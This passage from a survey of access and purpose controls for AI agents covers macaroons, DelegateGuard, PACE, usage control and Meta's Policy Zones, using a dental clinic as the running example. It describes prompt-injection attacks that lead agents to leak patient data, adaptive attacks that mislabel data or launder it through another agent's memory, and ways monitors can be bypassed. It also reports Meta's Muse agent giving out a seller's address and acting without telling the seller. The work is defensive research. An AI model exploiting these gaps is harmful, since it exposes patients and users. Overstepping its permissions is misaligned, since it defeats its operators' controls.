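3. The helper passes the task to another program that only needs to read. It computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "operation = read") and passes on s₂ with both caveats.
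4. When the program makes a request, the service repeats the calculation from K. It accepts the request only if the result matches s₂ and the request satisfies both caveats.

The program can't remove "operation = read" because it would need s₁, which it can't compute from s₂. It can add more caveats without contacting the service. Since a request must satisfy every caveat, each new one either narrows the authority or leaves it unchanged. A caveat can also require recent proof from another service, such as proof that a certain user is logged in.

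Birgisson and colleagues include purpose among the things a caveat can restrict. But the service can evaluate a caveat only from what it can observe about the request. It can check the day and the operation directly, but for "purpose = appointments" it may have to rely on what the requester claims.

Anyone who copies a macaroon can use it unless a caveat prevents that, so services often make macaroons expire quickly. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes a version for agents that ties each token to one agent. It reports that this system, about 160 lines of Python, blocked four threats, including a stolen token, that all succeeded without it. Choosing the caveats is harder than enforcing them. *CAPMAS* (2026), which also passes macaroons between agents, describes deriving perfectly minimal permissions from arbitrary plain-language requests as intractable. It instead searches for the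 existing permissions that best match the request.

### How DelegateGuard narrows a grant

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo et al., 2026) makes purpose part of the capability. Each of its capabilities refers to a grant with seven parts. The table shows these parts for the clinic, where the main agent moves an appointment and asks a helper to write and send the confirmation.

| Part of the grant | Main agent | Helper |
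|---|---|---|
| Holder | Main agent | Helper |
| Purpose | appointments | appointments/confirm |
| Data labels | Contact details, appointment times, treatment records | Contact details, appointment times |
| Operations | Read, transform, transmit, delegate | Transform, transmit |
| Sinks | Calendar, appointment notes, messages to the helper, this patient's address | This patient's address |
| Remaining delegation depth | 1 | 0 |
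| Revoked | No | No |

Ordinary software outside the model, which Tran-Truong and colleagues call the trusted adapter, creates the main agent's grant from the user's request. The connectors that fetch data attach the labels. When an agent wants to move data, it proposes an action with a purpose, an operation, a sink and the labels on the data. A reference monitor allows the action only if it meets all these conditions:

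- The agent proposing the action holds the capability.
- The action's purpose is the same as the grant's purpose or lies below it.
- The grant includes the operation, the sink and every label on the data.
- Nobody has revoked the grant or any grant from which it descends.

Purposes are text strings. One purpose is within another if it starts with the other's full text followed by a slash, so "appointments/confirm" is within "appointments".

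An agent can delegate only while its own grant is active and has some delegation depth left. The new grant's purpose must be the same as the old grant's or lie below it. Its labels, operations and sinks must all come from the old grant, and its depth must be smaller. In the clinic, the helper can send the confirmation because doing so meets every condition. If a planted instruction leads it to try to send the patient's details to a stranger, the monitor refuses because the stranger's address is not among the helper's sinks. The helper also can't create another agent with access to the advertising service, because it has no delegation depth left and even the main agent's grant doesn't include that sink.

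If the receptionist cancels the request, the system revokes the main agent's grant and every grant below it. A helper waiting in a queue can then no longer send the confirmation.

These rules guarantee that every data transfer passing through the monitor traces back through a chain of active grants to one that the adapter issued, and that each later grant is no broader than the one it derives from. Tran-Truong and colleagues argue this by induction: only the adapter can start a chain, the monitor adds a grant only after checking that it is no broader than the previous one, and data moves only after the authorisation test. The guarantee would not cover a tool that opens its own internet connection.

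### What the experiments measured

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the DelegateGuard monitor on five office tasks: sorting email, scheduling, summarising a contract, reviewing code and writing customer notes. They combined each task with three ways to plant an instruction and three violations, namely sending data outside, passing on excessive authority and acting after revocation. DelegateGuard blocked all 45 scripted violations and allowed all 45 matching legitimate actions. They call this a conformance check because every violation broke a rule that the monitor was built to enforce. They ran the same kind of check on 517,401 emails from the energy company Enron, which showed that the software works at that scale, though the monitor did not read the emails' text.

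In tests, two small language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of 45 attacks, and the DelegateGuard monitor blocked each of those actions. In a longer test, agents running on Qwen2.5-7B exchanged messages and could try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without DelegateGuard and in 9 with it, and the agents completed all 45 legitimate tasks. A current model would probably follow fewer planted instructions even without a monitor, so the drop from 38 to 9 depends partly on the choice of model.

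All nine remaining leaks occurred in code review. Each task had nine attacked runs, so DelegateGuard failed in every attacked run of that task. The code reviewer had to post a comment about a security flaw that was still confidential, and people outside the organisation could read the comments.

Tran-Truong and colleagues then wrote 26 attacks for an adversary who knows the rules, most of which stay within the granted authority. In some, the agent declares that confidential data has no label, or passes it through another agent's memory. They compared DelegateGuard with simpler defences:

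| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate tasks wrongly blocked, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| List of allowed sinks | 3 | 0 |
| Label flow alone | 3 | 0 |
| Output monitor | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

The output monitor blocked any message that contained the secret, including replies that were supposed to contain it. DelegateGuard leaked as often as a plain list of sinks, again only through the public code comments. In two further tests, DelegateGuard refused all ten actions, while the list allowed them all. In five of these cases a worker tried to finish a cancelled task, and in the other five it tried to send the wrong kind of data to an allowed sink.

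The leak rate therefore depends a good deal on the choice of tasks. When Tran-Truong and colleagues repeated the attacks on three more tasks with public sinks, 36 of 84 succeeded. When they treated every legitimate sink as internal, none of the attacks on DelegateGuard counted as a leak.

The tests also covered mistakes in the adapter. Adding one outside web address to the main grant "for convenience" let 30 of the original 45 attacks through. The monitor correctly enforced the faulty grant, so it stopped only the attacks that came after revocation.

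### Why an authorised public sink can leak

Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that the leaks through public comments come from the monitor's design, not a bug in their program. Their Proposition 1 covers any monitor whose decisions depend on the holder, purpose, labels, operation, sink and chain of grants, but not on the content or volume of the data. If an active grant authorises a sink that outsiders can observe, secret content can leave through it with the monitor's permission.

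The proof starts with a legitimate action that the monitor allows at the sink, then replaces the data with a secret and leaves everything the monitor examines unchanged. Because the monitor receives the same inputs, it must allow this action too, and an outsider reads the secret.

Suppose the clinic's agent also answers public reviews. One reply thanks a patient for their comments, and another mentions the patient's gum disease. If the holder, purpose, labels and other details are the same for both replies, the monitor will allow both or neither.

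The proof depends on the labels staying the same. This can happen either because the secret has a label that the sink is allowed to receive, as in the code review, or because the agent declares the labels itself and leaves one out. If reliable software tracked labels from the source, the reply about gum disease would have the "treatment records" label, and the monitor could block it. Reliable tracking therefore limits the leak to material whose label the sink accepts, but the monitor still cannot distinguish a harmless sentence from a harmful one within that material.

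An operator can avoid the problem by restricting what the tool can send, for instance to a few fixed replies. The operator can also add a check on the content or require an authorised person to release the data (declassification).

### How much the purpose field does

The experiments give little evidence that the purpose field protected anything. As in the scheme of Byun and colleagues, whoever makes the request also states its purpose, so a helper that follows a planted instruction can still give "appointments/confirm" as its purpose. Attacks that manipulated the purpose text failed, but Tran-Truong and colleagues say this was because the label and sink restrictions still applied. Those restrictions would have stopped the attacks even if the grants had contained no purpose.

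One test of the adapter gave the main grant a wider purpose. No attacks succeeded, but the monitor blocked all 45 legitimate tasks. Under the paper's definition, a wider purpose should accept everything a narrower one does, so the refusals probably came from how the prototype writes its purpose names. They don't show that the prototype can judge a purpose. None of the experiments removed the purpose field, so the field's separate contribution is unknown.

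In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) acknowledge the same weakness in their own system. The model declares an intent with each tool call, and the system checks it against a list of intents allowed for that tool. A money transfer, for example, may be for paying a bill or sending a payment. They warn that the declaration should not be trusted as an assurance that the action is harmless. It ties the resulting token to one intent, so the agent can't reuse it for another. A separate check protects against planted payment details by refusing any recipient that appears only in untrusted content. With GPT-5.4, no attacks succeeded on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another benchmark of planted instructions.

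An investigator can still compare a stated purpose with the rest of the log, and checking the purpose can catch an honest mistake by a program that always states it correctly. A stated purpose would be more useful if the code of a single-purpose tool supplied it, because the model could not then choose a convenient one.

### PACE and Agent libOS

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives each capability from the user's authenticated request and limits it by purpose, resource, arguments, budget, expiry and delegation depth. Text from the model cannot create or widen a capability. Just before a tool runs, the software checks whether the capability covers the call's effects. It also checks where the call's content came from, by building a graph of how data has moved and looking for paths from secrets or untrusted text to a harmful effect.

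PACE also searches outgoing data for registered secrets, including some encoded copies. It is therefore not blind to content in the sense of Proposition 1, but it can miss a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split into pieces. This gap is serious for a clinic because a model can easily rewrite "periodontitis" as "gum disease".

On AgentDojo, the strongest group of attacks succeeded between 0% and 8.1% of the time against PACE, depending on the model, compared with 48% to 100% without a defence. PACE reduced the share of tasks the agents completed by less than three percentage points for each model. In a smaller test, none of 30 attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded. The guarantee about data paths applies only to a stricter version of PACE. The version Li and colleagues tested can restore a call that the path check has blocked if the capability check accepts it.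 On a subset of AgentDojo, each check alone stopped every attack, but the agent completed 65% of its tasks with the capability check and only 14% with the path check.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) addresses long-running agents that acquire new tools, memories and helpers. An outgoing call needs two separate permissions, one to perform the operation and one to send data to the recipient. A limit set for the current task can further restrict the agent's capabilities. Revocation also remains in effect after a restart. If the clinic withdraws access to treatment records on Tuesday and then starts a new copy of the agent from Monday's saved state, the copy does not regain access.

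For some sensitive transfers, Agent libOS prompts a person to approve the exact data and recipient. The approval works once and leaves the data's labels unchanged. In tests of the whole system, all 33 tasks succeeded, with no unauthorised effects and no wrongful refusals among 119 cases. Zhang notes that the system cannot stop a trusted recipient from forwarding data, and that an administrator with direct access to the database can alter its records.

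Narrowing each grant leaves some problems with delegated authority unsolved. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of an agent that may buy one item and allows each of two helpers to buy one. Neither helper exceeds the agent's limit, but together they can buy two items, so the system needs a shared count. Restrictions can also disappear when one program translates them for another. If a user allows an agent to send a summary to Alice, but the resulting credential only specifies permission to send mail, the mail service may correctly accept it for a message to Bob. Revoking a grant can stop later requests but can't recall information that a recipient already has.

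### The clinic cases under capabilities

Capabilities block the email to a stranger in case one if the grant names the patient's own address as the sink. If the grant names only "email", it also allows the stranger's address, just as the attacker's account was allowed in Mellafe Zuvic's demonstration. The clinic's software could take the patient's address from its patient list, except for new patients.

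In case two, where a diagnosis ends up in an appointment note, the risk depends on which agent writes the note. A helper whose grant covers only contact details and appointment times could write it without receiving the treatment record. The main agent poses a greater risk because its grant includes treatment records as a label and appointment notes as a sink. DelegateGuard checks labels and sinks separately, so any data covered by the grant may go to any sink in it, and the monitor would allow the main agent to put the diagnosis in the note.

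The clinic could give the main agent two capabilities, one for reading treatment records and another for writing notes that don't contain data from those records. This would work only if the "treatment records" label stayed on the diagnosis while the model wrote the note. Tran-Truong and colleagues assume that labels survive such steps, but DelegateGuard needs something like the label tracking in FIDES for that assumption to hold.

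In case three, the clinic's own software issues the main grant, so it can add the advertising service as a sink and enter "marketing" as the purpose. Attenuation keeps agents within the authority the clinic gives them, but does not limit what authority the clinic can give.

A macaroon could restrict the clinic if someone else issued it. Suppose an outside body stored the patients' phone numbers and released one for advertising only with proof that the patient had consented. The clinic could not remove this caveat from the macaroon because it would not have the body's secret key. But the clinic also needs the numbers to arrange appointments. Once its agent obtains a number for that purpose, the clinic has a copy, and the macaroon controls only further requests to the outside body.

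## Usage control and purpose labels inside a company

Usage control governs data after someone has obtained it, when a macaroon or an access list no longer has any effect. Its rules can limit how long recipients keep the data, how often they use it and for what purpose. Researchers worked out much of the theory in the 2000s. Meta, which combines purpose restrictions with IFC, has published the fullest account of purpose checks in daily operation.

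### Checks that continue during use

Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (2004), start from a limit of traditional access control. The system checks a request once, grants access and usually doesn't check again, however long the access lasts. In their model, UCON, a decision can depend on three factors:

- Authorisations compare the attributes of the requester and the data with a set of rules. The clinic's agent might be entitled to open the record of any patient with a booking.
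- Obligations are actions that the requester has to perform, such as confirming a patient's date of birth before changing a booking.
- Conditions concern the surroundings, such as whether the clinic is open or its network is under attack.

Software can check each factor before access, during it, or both. If a patient cancels while the agent is working on the booking, an ongoing authorisation check fails and the software ends the agent's access to the record.

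Using data can also change the attributes that later decisions depend on. For example, the clinic could count the records its agent opens and refuse access after the twentieth in a day. Park and Sandhu classify their models by the factor, the time of the check and the time of any such update. They exclude combinations with no practical use, which leaves 16 basic models: seven for authorisations, seven for obligations and two for conditions. Conditions have only two because checking the time or the state of the network never changes an attribute of the requester or the data.

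UCON covers both a publisher who wants to control what customers do with an e-book and a person who wants to control what a company does with their personal details, but the core model leaves out the relationships between these parties. It also includes only obligations that apply before or during use, so it doesn't cover a duty to delete a phone number after the appointment.

*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) calls UCON the closest ancestor of access control for agents, but notes that it was not designed for a requester that chooses its own operations, or for effects in systems that belong to other people. UCON's ongoing checks decide whether one use of a resource may continue. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) keeps ongoing checks but uses them to decide how much freedom to act an agent should still have, given the current evidence about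 it.

### Duties that remain after the data has left

In *Distributed Usage Control*, Pretschner, Hilty and Basin discuss duties that apply after data is released. They call the party that releases data the provider and the party that receives it the consumer, and an organisation can be each at different times. Provisions are rules about the past and present, which the provider can check before releasing the data. Obligations are rules about the consumer's future conduct, and they can set a time limit, cap the number of copies, require a notice to the data's owner at each use, or restrict the purposes for which the data is used.

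Suppose the clinic's agent saves a patient's phone number in its memory and passes it to a company that delivers text messages. The clinic's policy allows the agent and the company to hold the number only if the patient has a booking. Each may use it only for reminders, may send at most two, and must delete it within 24 hours after the appointment.

| Rule | Agent's memory, on the clinic's system | Messaging company |
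|---|---|---|
| Patient has a booking | Software checks before saving the number | Software checks before sending the number |
| At most two reminders | The reminder tool refuses a third | The clinic can limit its own requests, but not what else the company sends |
| Delete within 24 hours | Software deletes the entry | The company reports that it has run a deletion command |
| Use only for reminders | Software can check if the number keeps its label | The clinic mostly has to trust the company |

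*Distributed Usage Control* calls an obligation controllable if the provider can ensure that the consumer meets it, and observable if the provider can detect a breach. To turn a written policy into one that software can apply, the provider first identifies the controllable obligations, then the observable ones. It weakens as many of the others as it can until they become observable. Finally, it attaches a response, called a compensation, to each observable breach. For example, the clinic might stop sending numbers to the messaging company if no deletion report arrives. Pretschner and colleagues compare this to traffic light cameras, which can't stop a driver from running a red light but let the police issue a fine.

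Breaking a weakened obligation must imply that the consumer has broken the original. If the company never ran a deletion command, it still has the number, so the clinic can act on a missing report. But meeting the weakened obligation doesn't prove that the company met the original, since it may have run the command and kept a backup, and the clinic would see nothing wrong.

When the provider can neither control nor observe an obligation, even in a weaker form, it has to rely on the consumer's promise. This will often be true of purpose restrictions, since the messaging company could use the number for its own marketing without the clinic noticing.

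Pretschner later led research on usage control in Munich, and TUM's *Overview* of that work explains why such rules need information flow tracking. A downloaded picture can exist as network packets, a cached file and an image on the screen, and a rule about the picture has to cover every copy. The researchers therefore built monitors that follow data between these forms in operating systems, browsers and other software.

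Those monitors could prevent a forbidden action or only record it. When a monitor blocked an operation, the program that had requested it often crashed because its developers had not planned for a refusal. Users also disliked being blocked and sometimes found ways around the controls. The group therefore turned mainly to detection. An agent should cope better with a refusal, since the software can return it as a tool result. But the model may then look for another way to reach the same goal, as some users did.

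Detection alone would be too late for a leaked diagnosis, because a later penalty can't make the recipient forget it. A survey, *Usage Control Specification, Enforcement, and Robustness* (2022), concludes that usage control needs both preventive and detective mechanisms. Either kind can fail if a dishonest recipient runs the monitor on its own machines. *Trustworthy Distributed Usage Control Enforcement in Heterogeneous Trusted Computing Environments* (2025) investigates trusted computing as a remedy, in which hardware lets one party verify which software another party's machine is running.

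### Why Meta built Policy Zones

Policy Zones is Meta's IFC system for restricting data to its permitted purposes. Meta had strong reason to want one, since its 2019 settlement with the FTC restricted its use of phone numbers. In a leaked document obtained by Vice, the company's privacy engineers wrote that they could not confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose", even though regulators expected them to. A Facebook spokesperson replied that it was inaccurate to conclude from the document that the company could not comply with privacy regulations, IAPP reported.

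Meta explains in its introduction to Policy Zones that it had relied on "point checks", which were access lists for each dataset and conditions that engineers wrote into the code wherever it used restricted data. The access lists worked only if every dataset had a single purpose, so Meta had to keep data for different purposes physically apart. Engineers also had to audit the checks again whenever the code changed. This took too much work once a restriction affected dozens of systems.

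### Annotations, zones and logging mode

Engineers first attach an annotation, Meta's term for a label, to a table, column, row or other piece of data. The annotation is a short name, such as MESSAGING_DATA, that describes only what the data is. The permitted purposes and other flow rules are in a separate configuration. In an early version, each annotation contained both the description and the rules, and when a program combined data with different restrictions, the annotations conflicted in ways that were hard to resolve. Because the rules are now separate, engineers can change a policy without relabeling the data.

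A zone is a boundary around one web request, function or database query that handles annotated data. Meta explains how zones work with an invented rule about fruit, but the same steps would apply to the clinic's phone numbers if the clinic had such a system:

1. A request reads the annotated numbers. Policy Zones reports a violation because nobody has declared what the request is for.
2. An engineer puts the annotation on the request, which creates a zone that also covers every function the request calls.
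3. The software follows the numbers as the request runs. It reports two more violations because the request writes the numbers to two logs without the annotation.
4. The engineer annotates the log that needs the numbers and removes the numbers from the other.
5. With no violations left, the engineer switches the zone from logging mode to enforcement. If a developer later adds a write to a place outside the zone, the software blocks it.

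In logging mode, the software reports violations but lets the program continue, so a new restriction doesn't immediately break a working product. For each violation, the engineer can extend the annotation to the destination if the use is permitted, block the flow if it isn't, or reclassify the flow if the restricted data doesn't actually pass along it.

### The messaging example

In a later post about large-scale data processing, Meta follows Messenger's delivery records through the whole system. These records include the delivery times and statuses of messages, but not their contents. Meta uses them to keep the chat service reliable and to detect abuse.

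1. The code that records the data carries the MESSAGING_DATA annotation. It writes to a queue called Scribe, and Policy Zones checks that the receiving part of the queue has the same annotation.
2. Other software copies the data from the queue into tables in Meta's data warehouse, one section for each period.
3. An engineer writes a daily query in SQL, the standard language for databases. It reads the table "message_metadata", counts the messages each user sent and writes the totals to "messages_sent".
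4. Before the query runs, a parser extracts its inputs, its output and the operations between them.
5. The Policy Evaluation Service checks whether the data may flow in this way. If "messages_sent" lacks the annotation, the engineer receives an error message with suggested repairs.
6. If the flow passes, the service issues a cryptographically signed token. The machines that run the query present the token to the permission service that guards the tables.

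Under ordinary access control, the permission service received isolated requests, such as one to read table A and another to write table B, and could not detect that data would pass from A to B. The token solves this problem by showing that another service has already checked the whole flow.

In step 5, the service collects the purpose restrictions of every table the query reads and compares each with the query's intended purpose. One failure makes the whole flow unsafe. If the sources have annotations g₁ to gₙ, and P(g) is the set of purposes allowed for annotation g, a query for purpose p passes this check only if

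p ∈ P(g₁) ∩ P(g₂) ∩ … ∩ P(gₙ)

If one table allows spam detection and reliability work, and another allows spam detection and advertising, a query that combines them may serve only spam detection. This rule intersects sets of permitted purposes, just as FIDES intersects sets of permitted readers. Some flows also need a check that each user has consented to the use.

Meta trains models, such as spam filters, on this data too. A training job inherits the annotations of the data it reads and passes them to everything it produces, including temporary tables and the finished model. Each job also has a "model type", which specifies its business purpose. The check applies to the whole job rather than to each row of data, just as the warehouse check applies to a whole query.

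Annotating a finished model can help Meta control its later uses inside the company, which partly meets the rule that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want for trained models.

The check still needs someone to supply the intended purpose. An engineer selects a training job's model type and can override the annotations that the software infers. This resembles the self-declared purposes in Byun and colleagues' work, but it is harder to abuse. Separate controls limit who may create, attach or remove an annotation, and a model type stays with a project instead of changing with every request. If an engineer chose the wrong model type, the check could still work correctly but apply the rules for the wrong purpose.

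### Finding where the data already goes

A company that introduces such a system has to find out where its existing code has already sent data. Meta does this through data lineage, a map of how data moves from one table, log or model to another. Meta gives the example of religious views on Facebook Dating, which it may use to suggest partners but not to personalise other Facebook products.

Part of the map comes from analysing code without running it, which can produce false alarms about code that never runs. Another part comes from Privacy Probes, a tool that samples live requests and compares the data that enters with the data that leaves. Meta gives three examples:

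| Data entering | Data leaving | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Atheist" | "Atheist" | Exact match, high confidence |
| "Buddhist" | A longer record containing "Buddhist" | Partial match, high confidence |
| "Catholic" and "Christian" | A count of 2 | No match, low confidence |

Privacy Probes keeps flows of the last type for human reviewers, since the count may come from the religious data even though it contains none of the same words. Engineers then go through the map in rounds, discarding irrelevant branches and following the rest further. Before any of this could start, Meta had to list, describe and annotate millions of data assets, which took several years.

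### Scale, cost and outside scrutiny

Meta reports that Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets in its warehouse and examines tens of millions of data flows a day, from hundreds of thousands of distinct queries. Meta also reports trillions of consent checks an hour. These figures measure how much the system handles, not how often it wrongly allows or blocks a flow.

Early versions of Policy Zones used too much computing power for Meta's busiest systems. Meta says redesigns made it ten times as efficient as those versions, but that figure does not show how much computing the checks now add to each query. Integrating Policy Zones with the company's other systems took years. Applying one complex restriction can involve hundreds or thousands of engineers, which suggests that a clinic could use such a system only if a supplier had already built it into the clinic's software.

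*Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025), a talk by a Meta engineer, describes three early designs that looked sound but had to change: passing policies automatically from service to service, using a single policy for every purpose restriction, and checking all access to a data store at one central point. Meta also gave up an expressive policy language because engineers couldn't work out why it had blocked a data flow. It now uses labels with no hierarchy and handles most exceptions through reclassification, which moves part of the judgement from the written rule to whoever approves the exception.

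Policy Zones also has gaps in coverage. Meta acknowledged that some systems without it still used the older point checks. Meta also could not always tell which outputs depended on which inputs in what it calls opaque operators, such as short programs in a general-purpose language. For some of these, it went back to keeping the data and the processing in separate silos.

Meta has published a detailed description of Policy Zones, but no independent test of the system appears to be public. Meta's *Privacy progress update* claims that the system provides "strong guarantees" and mentions an independent assessment of the company's overall privacy programme. The FTC has released one such assessment, but it is so heavily redacted that readers can learn little from it, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. Meta responded that the FTC had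 decided on the redactions, with input from Meta and the assessor, to protect confidential commercial information.

### Generative AI and Meta's agent

Meta (2025) extended this infrastructure to its AI glasses, whose wearers can ask a language model about what they see. When an app calls the model, the lineage system records the model version, the input and the output. A later job to train a model on the wearers' interactions starts only if all its data is permitted for that purpose.

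In a June case study, Meta (2026) describes using a model to help classify data. The model receives evidence for and against a classification, weighted by reliability, but not the existing privacy label, which it might simply repeat. This could reduce the work of keeping annotations accurate, but it doesn't track data through an agent.

Meta released an agent called Muse in September 2026. Each user's copy runs on a separate virtual computer in the cloud, and Meta (2026) says a second agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Sentinel can allow an action, block it or refer it to the user. Sentinel therefore controls outgoing actions, but Meta does not appear to have published any account of Policy Zones tracking data through Muse's context.

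An early incident shows why such a gate may not be enough. Sataua (2026) reports in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* that Muse gave a seller's home address to a Facebook Marketplace buyer and arranged a pickup without telling the seller. Buyers often need an address eventually, so the message may have looked ordinary to Sentinel, like the note with the diagnosis in the clinic's second case.

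Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) draws on internal posts by Meta employees who were using Muse. One employee received two bank balances, although he had never given Muse any banking details, and feared that they belonged to someone else. Another was surprised when Muse reminded her to answer a message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. A colleague then found that Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Muse used the Signal notification only to remind the phone's owner, so a check on outside recipients would not have blocked the reminder. A purpose label on the notification might have prevented it, if Muse had used such labels.

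### What an agent lacks that a database query has

Policy Zones can check a query in advance because the SQL names the tables the query reads and the table it writes. If a query reads only "message_metadata", restrictions on other tables don't affect it. A language model's context doesn't include a similar list of what the model reads and writes.

The cautious solution, as in the basic version of FIDES, is to treat the whole context as a source. Suppose the clinic's agent has read a treatment record, which it may use for treatment and appointments, and a list of people who asked for offers, which it may use only for marketing. The two sets of purposes have nothing in common:

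{treatment, appointments} ∩ {marketing} = ∅

Under Meta's rule, the agent could not then use anything it writes for any purpose, not even a reminder based only on the calendar. This label creep would happen much less in a warehouse, because a query about the calendar would not read the other two sources.

Matching inputs with outputs, as Privacy Probes does, would avoid that problem, but it works poorly when software transforms the data. Language models constantly rephrase and summarise, so many real flows would fall into the low-confidence group, and human reviewers can't check every sentence an agent writes. The records Meta keeps for its glasses help investigators by showing what entered the model and what came out, but they don't connect each part of the answer to its source.

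Logging mode also suits a warehouse better than an agent. A warehouse runs the same queries every day, so a few weeks of logs should include most of the flows that a new restriction would break. An agent chooses its steps separately for each request, so once enforcement begins it may use a combination of tools that wasn't logged.

A language model is an opaque operator by Meta's standards, and Meta fell back on silos for some opaque operators. A company deploying agents could do the same by running one agent for appointments and another for marketing, each with its own data and memory. The AEPD's advice on dividing an agent's memory is consistent with this approach. The hidden variables in FIDES could preserve some finer distinctions within each silo.

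Other parts of Policy Zones should work for agents with little change. An operator can annotate its databases and keep the purpose rules in a separate file. When a tool runs a SQL query, the operator can check that query in the usual way, at least until the result enters the model's context. A signed token could also let the patient database refuse any request that hasn't passed a flow check, even if the agent has permission to read the record.

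### How the clinic's three cases fare

Assume the clinic labels treatment records for use only in treatment and appointments, and phone numbers for use only in appointments. Assume it also gives each tool a fixed purpose and tracks the labels through the agent as well as current methods allow.

A check that considers only the purpose would not stop the agent from obeying the email that tells it to send records to a stranger, because the clinic's email tool serves appointments and may receive data for appointments. The clinic also has to restrict the recipients, as FIDES and DelegateGuard do. Usage control could at least limit the damage. If the agent may open only one patient's record per request, the stranger gets one record instead of the whole list.

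If the agent adds a diagnosis to an appointment note and the note keeps the treatment record's label, the software refuses to save it unless the clinic has given the notes a matching annotation. With that annotation, the agent can save the note, but the software checks again when marketing staff try to read it and blocks them because marketing is not a permitted purpose. A list of allowed tools does not provide this second check. However, the staff might also lose access to notes that mention only a new time. If the note loses the label, a duty to delete notes after the appointment would shorten the exposure but not prevent it.

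Purpose labels deal most directly with the third case, in which the clinic orders phone numbers to be uploaded to an advertising service. The tool's purpose is advertising and the numbers are for appointments only, so the software blocks the upload even though an authorised user ordered it. This would stop a receptionist who didn't know what the clinic had promised its patients.

It would not stop a manager who controls the rules, because that manager could add advertising to the permitted purposes, describe the upload tool as "patient communication", or approve the flow as an exception. Meta's limits on who may change an annotation make this harder for a single engineer, but everyone who holds those powers works for Meta.

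In the terms of *Distributed Usage Control*, the patient is the provider and the clinic is the consumer. The patient can't control what the clinic does with the number and usually can't observe it, so the patient has to trust the clinic to follow the purpose restriction. Meta at least has an outside assessor and an FTC order that it would risk breaking. A dental clinic normally has neither, so the rule protects patients only while the clinic chooses to follow it.

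## Turning a stated purpose into a policy a machine can check

A monitor enforces whatever policy it receives, including any mistakes in it, such as the unnecessary web address in the DelegateGuard tests. Someone has to write the policy in terms of tools, records and recipients, but the purpose is usually stated in ordinary language. In 2026, several research groups published systems that translate that purpose into rules, or that limit the harm when the rules are wrong.

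### The purpose in a notice and the purpose in a request

The clinic has two statements of purpose to work from. Its privacy notice, which limits the use of patients' data to arranging appointments, applies to every task for as long as it stands. A request such as "Move Ms Lee's check-up to Thursday" comes from one user and covers one task. A policy based on only one of these statements gets some actions wrong:

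| What the agent does | Fits the user's request | Fits the clinic's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Changes Ms Lee's calendar entry, as the receptionist asked | Yes | Yes |
| Also collects every patient's phone number for future reminders | No | Yes |
| Uploads phone numbers for advertising, as the manager ordered | Yes | No |
| Sends records to a stranger, as a planted email instructed | No | No |

The monitor should allow an action only if it fits both the notice and the request. If N is the set of actions that fit the notice and R is the set that fit the request, the permitted set is N ∩ R. For the manager's upload, this set is empty, so the agent should refuse the whole request.

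Neither set is easy to write down. The notice doesn't mention tools or database fields, and people don't state most of the limits on a request. For example, a receptionist who asks an agent to move Ms Lee's appointment doesn't add that it shouldn't open other patients' records.

The operator of a general assistant may have no purpose in mind beyond doing what the user asks. *Sapien* (2026) argues that this is too broad for a useful fixed policy. For example, a fixed policy must either always allow sending money or always forbid it, even though sending money may be right when the user has asked for refunds and theft when the user has asked for a summary of an inbox. Sapien therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task from the user's prompt. This model could also make mistakes, though *Sapien* describes it as much less exposed than the agent to what makes agents misbehave.

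### Errors in translated rules

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines a correct translation as one where the original text and the formal policy lead to the same decision in every state the system can reach. According to the paper, nobody can check this directly because natural language is ambiguous. For example, "only to arrange appointments" doesn't make clear whether the agent may text a patient who missed one.

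An access rule can pass a software syntax check and still be wrong. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) examines rules written by language models. In one type of error, a rule meant for "the assigned nurse" applied to anyone with the role of nurse. When a model wrote the rules directly, it left out the ownership condition in 60% of the rules that needed one and the status condition in 44% of the rules that needed one. These rules were too permissive but would have passed a syntax check.

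*Environment Steering* (2026) had a model write rules for requests such as summarising one patient's recent visit. For that request, the model wrote two rules for the final answer. One checked it against a blacklist, and the other barred references to other patients. The researchers corrected the rules for ten tasks by hand and used some of them as examples for the rest. They acknowledge that the generated rules may still be too strict, too permissive or incomplete.

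### How Purpose IR limits what an agent keeps

*Purpose IR* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) separates what an agent may read from what it may keep. In its main example, a user asks, "Do I have a meeting reminder?" To answer, the agent may need to read a notification that includes the sender's name, the time, the office and a phone number. The user asked only for a yes or no, but agents often copy such details into plans, summaries and memories, where later steps can use them.

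"IR" stands for intermediate representation, a form between the user's sentence and the running software. The system works in five steps:

1. A small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, reads only the user's task and proposes which information and operations it requires. The model doesn't receive the notification, so text planted there can't influence the proposal.
2. A deterministic compiler, which involves no language model, turns the proposal into a graph of typed steps. It rejects loops and missing references, and it does not accept a general container such as "message body" as something to release.
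3. The starting points of the graph, called leaves, collect evidence. A leaf can check whether something exists, count items, fetch a value or fill in a fixed set of fields.
4. Later steps combine the leaves' results but have no access to the original notification.
5. The software builds the saved state from declared outputs, or sinks, and discards everything else.

For the meeting question, the graph needs only one leaf, which checks whether a reminder exists. The leaf's yes-or-no answer is also the graph's sink. If the evidence is missing or contradictory, the answer stays unresolved, and the software doesn't release extra text to compensate.

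The same approach would suit the clinic's second case, in which the agent adds a diagnosis to an appointment note. A request to move an appointment and leave a note could compile to a graph that allows only the new time into the note. The agent could still read the treatment record to check how long the visit will take.

### Release confinement and purpose noninterference

Chen and colleagues prove two properties of this design. Release confinement means that every fact in the saved state comes from a declared sink and is based only on information that the program allows that sink to use. If A is the saved state and S is the set of sinks, then

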